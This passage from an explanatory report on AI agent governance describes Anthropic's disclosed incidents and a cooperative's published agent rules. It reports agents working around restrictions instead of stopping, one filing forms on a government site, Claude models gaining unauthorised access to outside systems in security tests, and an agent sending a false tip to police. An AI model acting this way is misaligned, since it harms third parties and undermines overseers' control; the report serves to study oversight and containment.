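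Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure would have shortened it by only about nine days.

#### Working around restrictions

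The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Some involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Fortune reports that in one of these, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government site when it should have stopped. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, but Anthropic has not named the organisations, so that detail is unconfirmed. Anthropic called the impact of all these cases minimal.

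In most of these cases, the agent could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence". The police tip seems to have been a different kind of failure, because nothing had blocked the agent. Anthropic thinks the agent was producing example content.

The cooperative could prevent a similar tip by adding a rule such as "contact no outside authority without the treasurer's approval". Another rule would do less to stop an agent that already works around restrictions. That agent needs limits it cannot change, such as a payment cap at the bank. The cooperative could also state in the mandate that leaving a job unfinished is acceptable, so that the agent has less reason to get around an obstacle.

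Anthropic's response relied heavily on external limits. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also changed its training, but acknowledged that training alone was not yet enough. In Anthropic's tests, new blocking software stopped every case in the report. This is a minimum standard because the company already knew about those cases, and how well the software stops unfamiliar ones matters more.

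Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies concerned. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

#### How often such failures happen

The police tip shows that an agent can send false information to an authority without anyone noticing for months, and how a list of prohibitions can fail. It doesn't show how often this happens. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the October report leaves out the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed and the share of runs affected.

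Even a full count of incidents can be hard to interpret, because the rate depends on which transcripts are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that this search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million.

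These rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The first stage of the scan selected only 9.2 million for closer review. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner that had been connected to the internet by mistake, so neither rate would apply to a building manager's agent. A cooperative that asks a supplier how often its agent fails in a certain way should also ask how many chances the agent had to fail that way.

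### Rules that a cooperative wrote for its agents

The Inference Cooperative, a member-owned body that gives its members access to AI models, has published rules for four agents that help run it. The table summarises the agents' jobs and limits, as given in the cooperative's *Agentic systems*.

| Job | Who may instruct the agent | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Run the computer systems day to day | The general manager and one other named account | No full control of the machine |
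| Answer questions about infrastructure | Any member in a restricted chat room | Cannot open files or run commands |
| Write social media posts | The general manager and the agent that runs the systems | Publishes only after the manager approves the exact draft |
| Produce designs and documents | The general manager and the steward of the design group | Can change only one collection of documents |

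The agent that any member of its chat room may instruct has few powers, while the most powerful agent, which runs the systems, takes instructions from only two accounts. A person has full control of the machine. The systems agent can enter the other agents' accounts but cannot install software or create users. The other three agents cannot enter one another's files. The document also has sections on what always needs a human and on an off switch.

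Some of these rules address failures in Anthropic's cases. The shop agent accepted one employee's word about how a whole department had voted, while most of the Inference Cooperative's agents take instructions only from named people. A requirement to approve the exact draft would have given a person the chance to read the police tip before the agent sent it, though it would have helped only if that person did read it. The people who wrote the test's instructions had to anticipate a false tip to forbid it, but a rule that a person approves every outgoing message doesn't require that foresight.

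The three less powerful agents can each spend $5 every 30 days. The system through which they reach AI models enforces this limit, so nobody can raise it by persuading an agent, the way customers talked the shop's agent into discounts. But the limit covers only the cost of running the models. The housing cooperative would need a similar limit on its bank account. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped the shop agent from selling cubes below cost, but a spending limit would not have.

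The agent that runs the systems is a weak point in the arrangement. It holds the main passwords and can instruct the agent that writes posts, so its mistakes could spread further than any other agent's. Permissions also don't solve the problem in Project Deal, because an agent can obey every rule and still get its members a poor price.

The published rules describe a design but don't report how well it has worked, and the evidence for similar measures is indirect. Required checks seemed to help in Anthropic's shop, although much else changed at the same time. Anthropic cut off internet access after its own incidents, which shows which safeguard it trusted but not how well containment works in a cooperative. Useful evidence would include how many drafts the general manager rejects, how often an agent reaches its spending limit, and how long it takes someone other than the manager to use the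 off switch in a drill.
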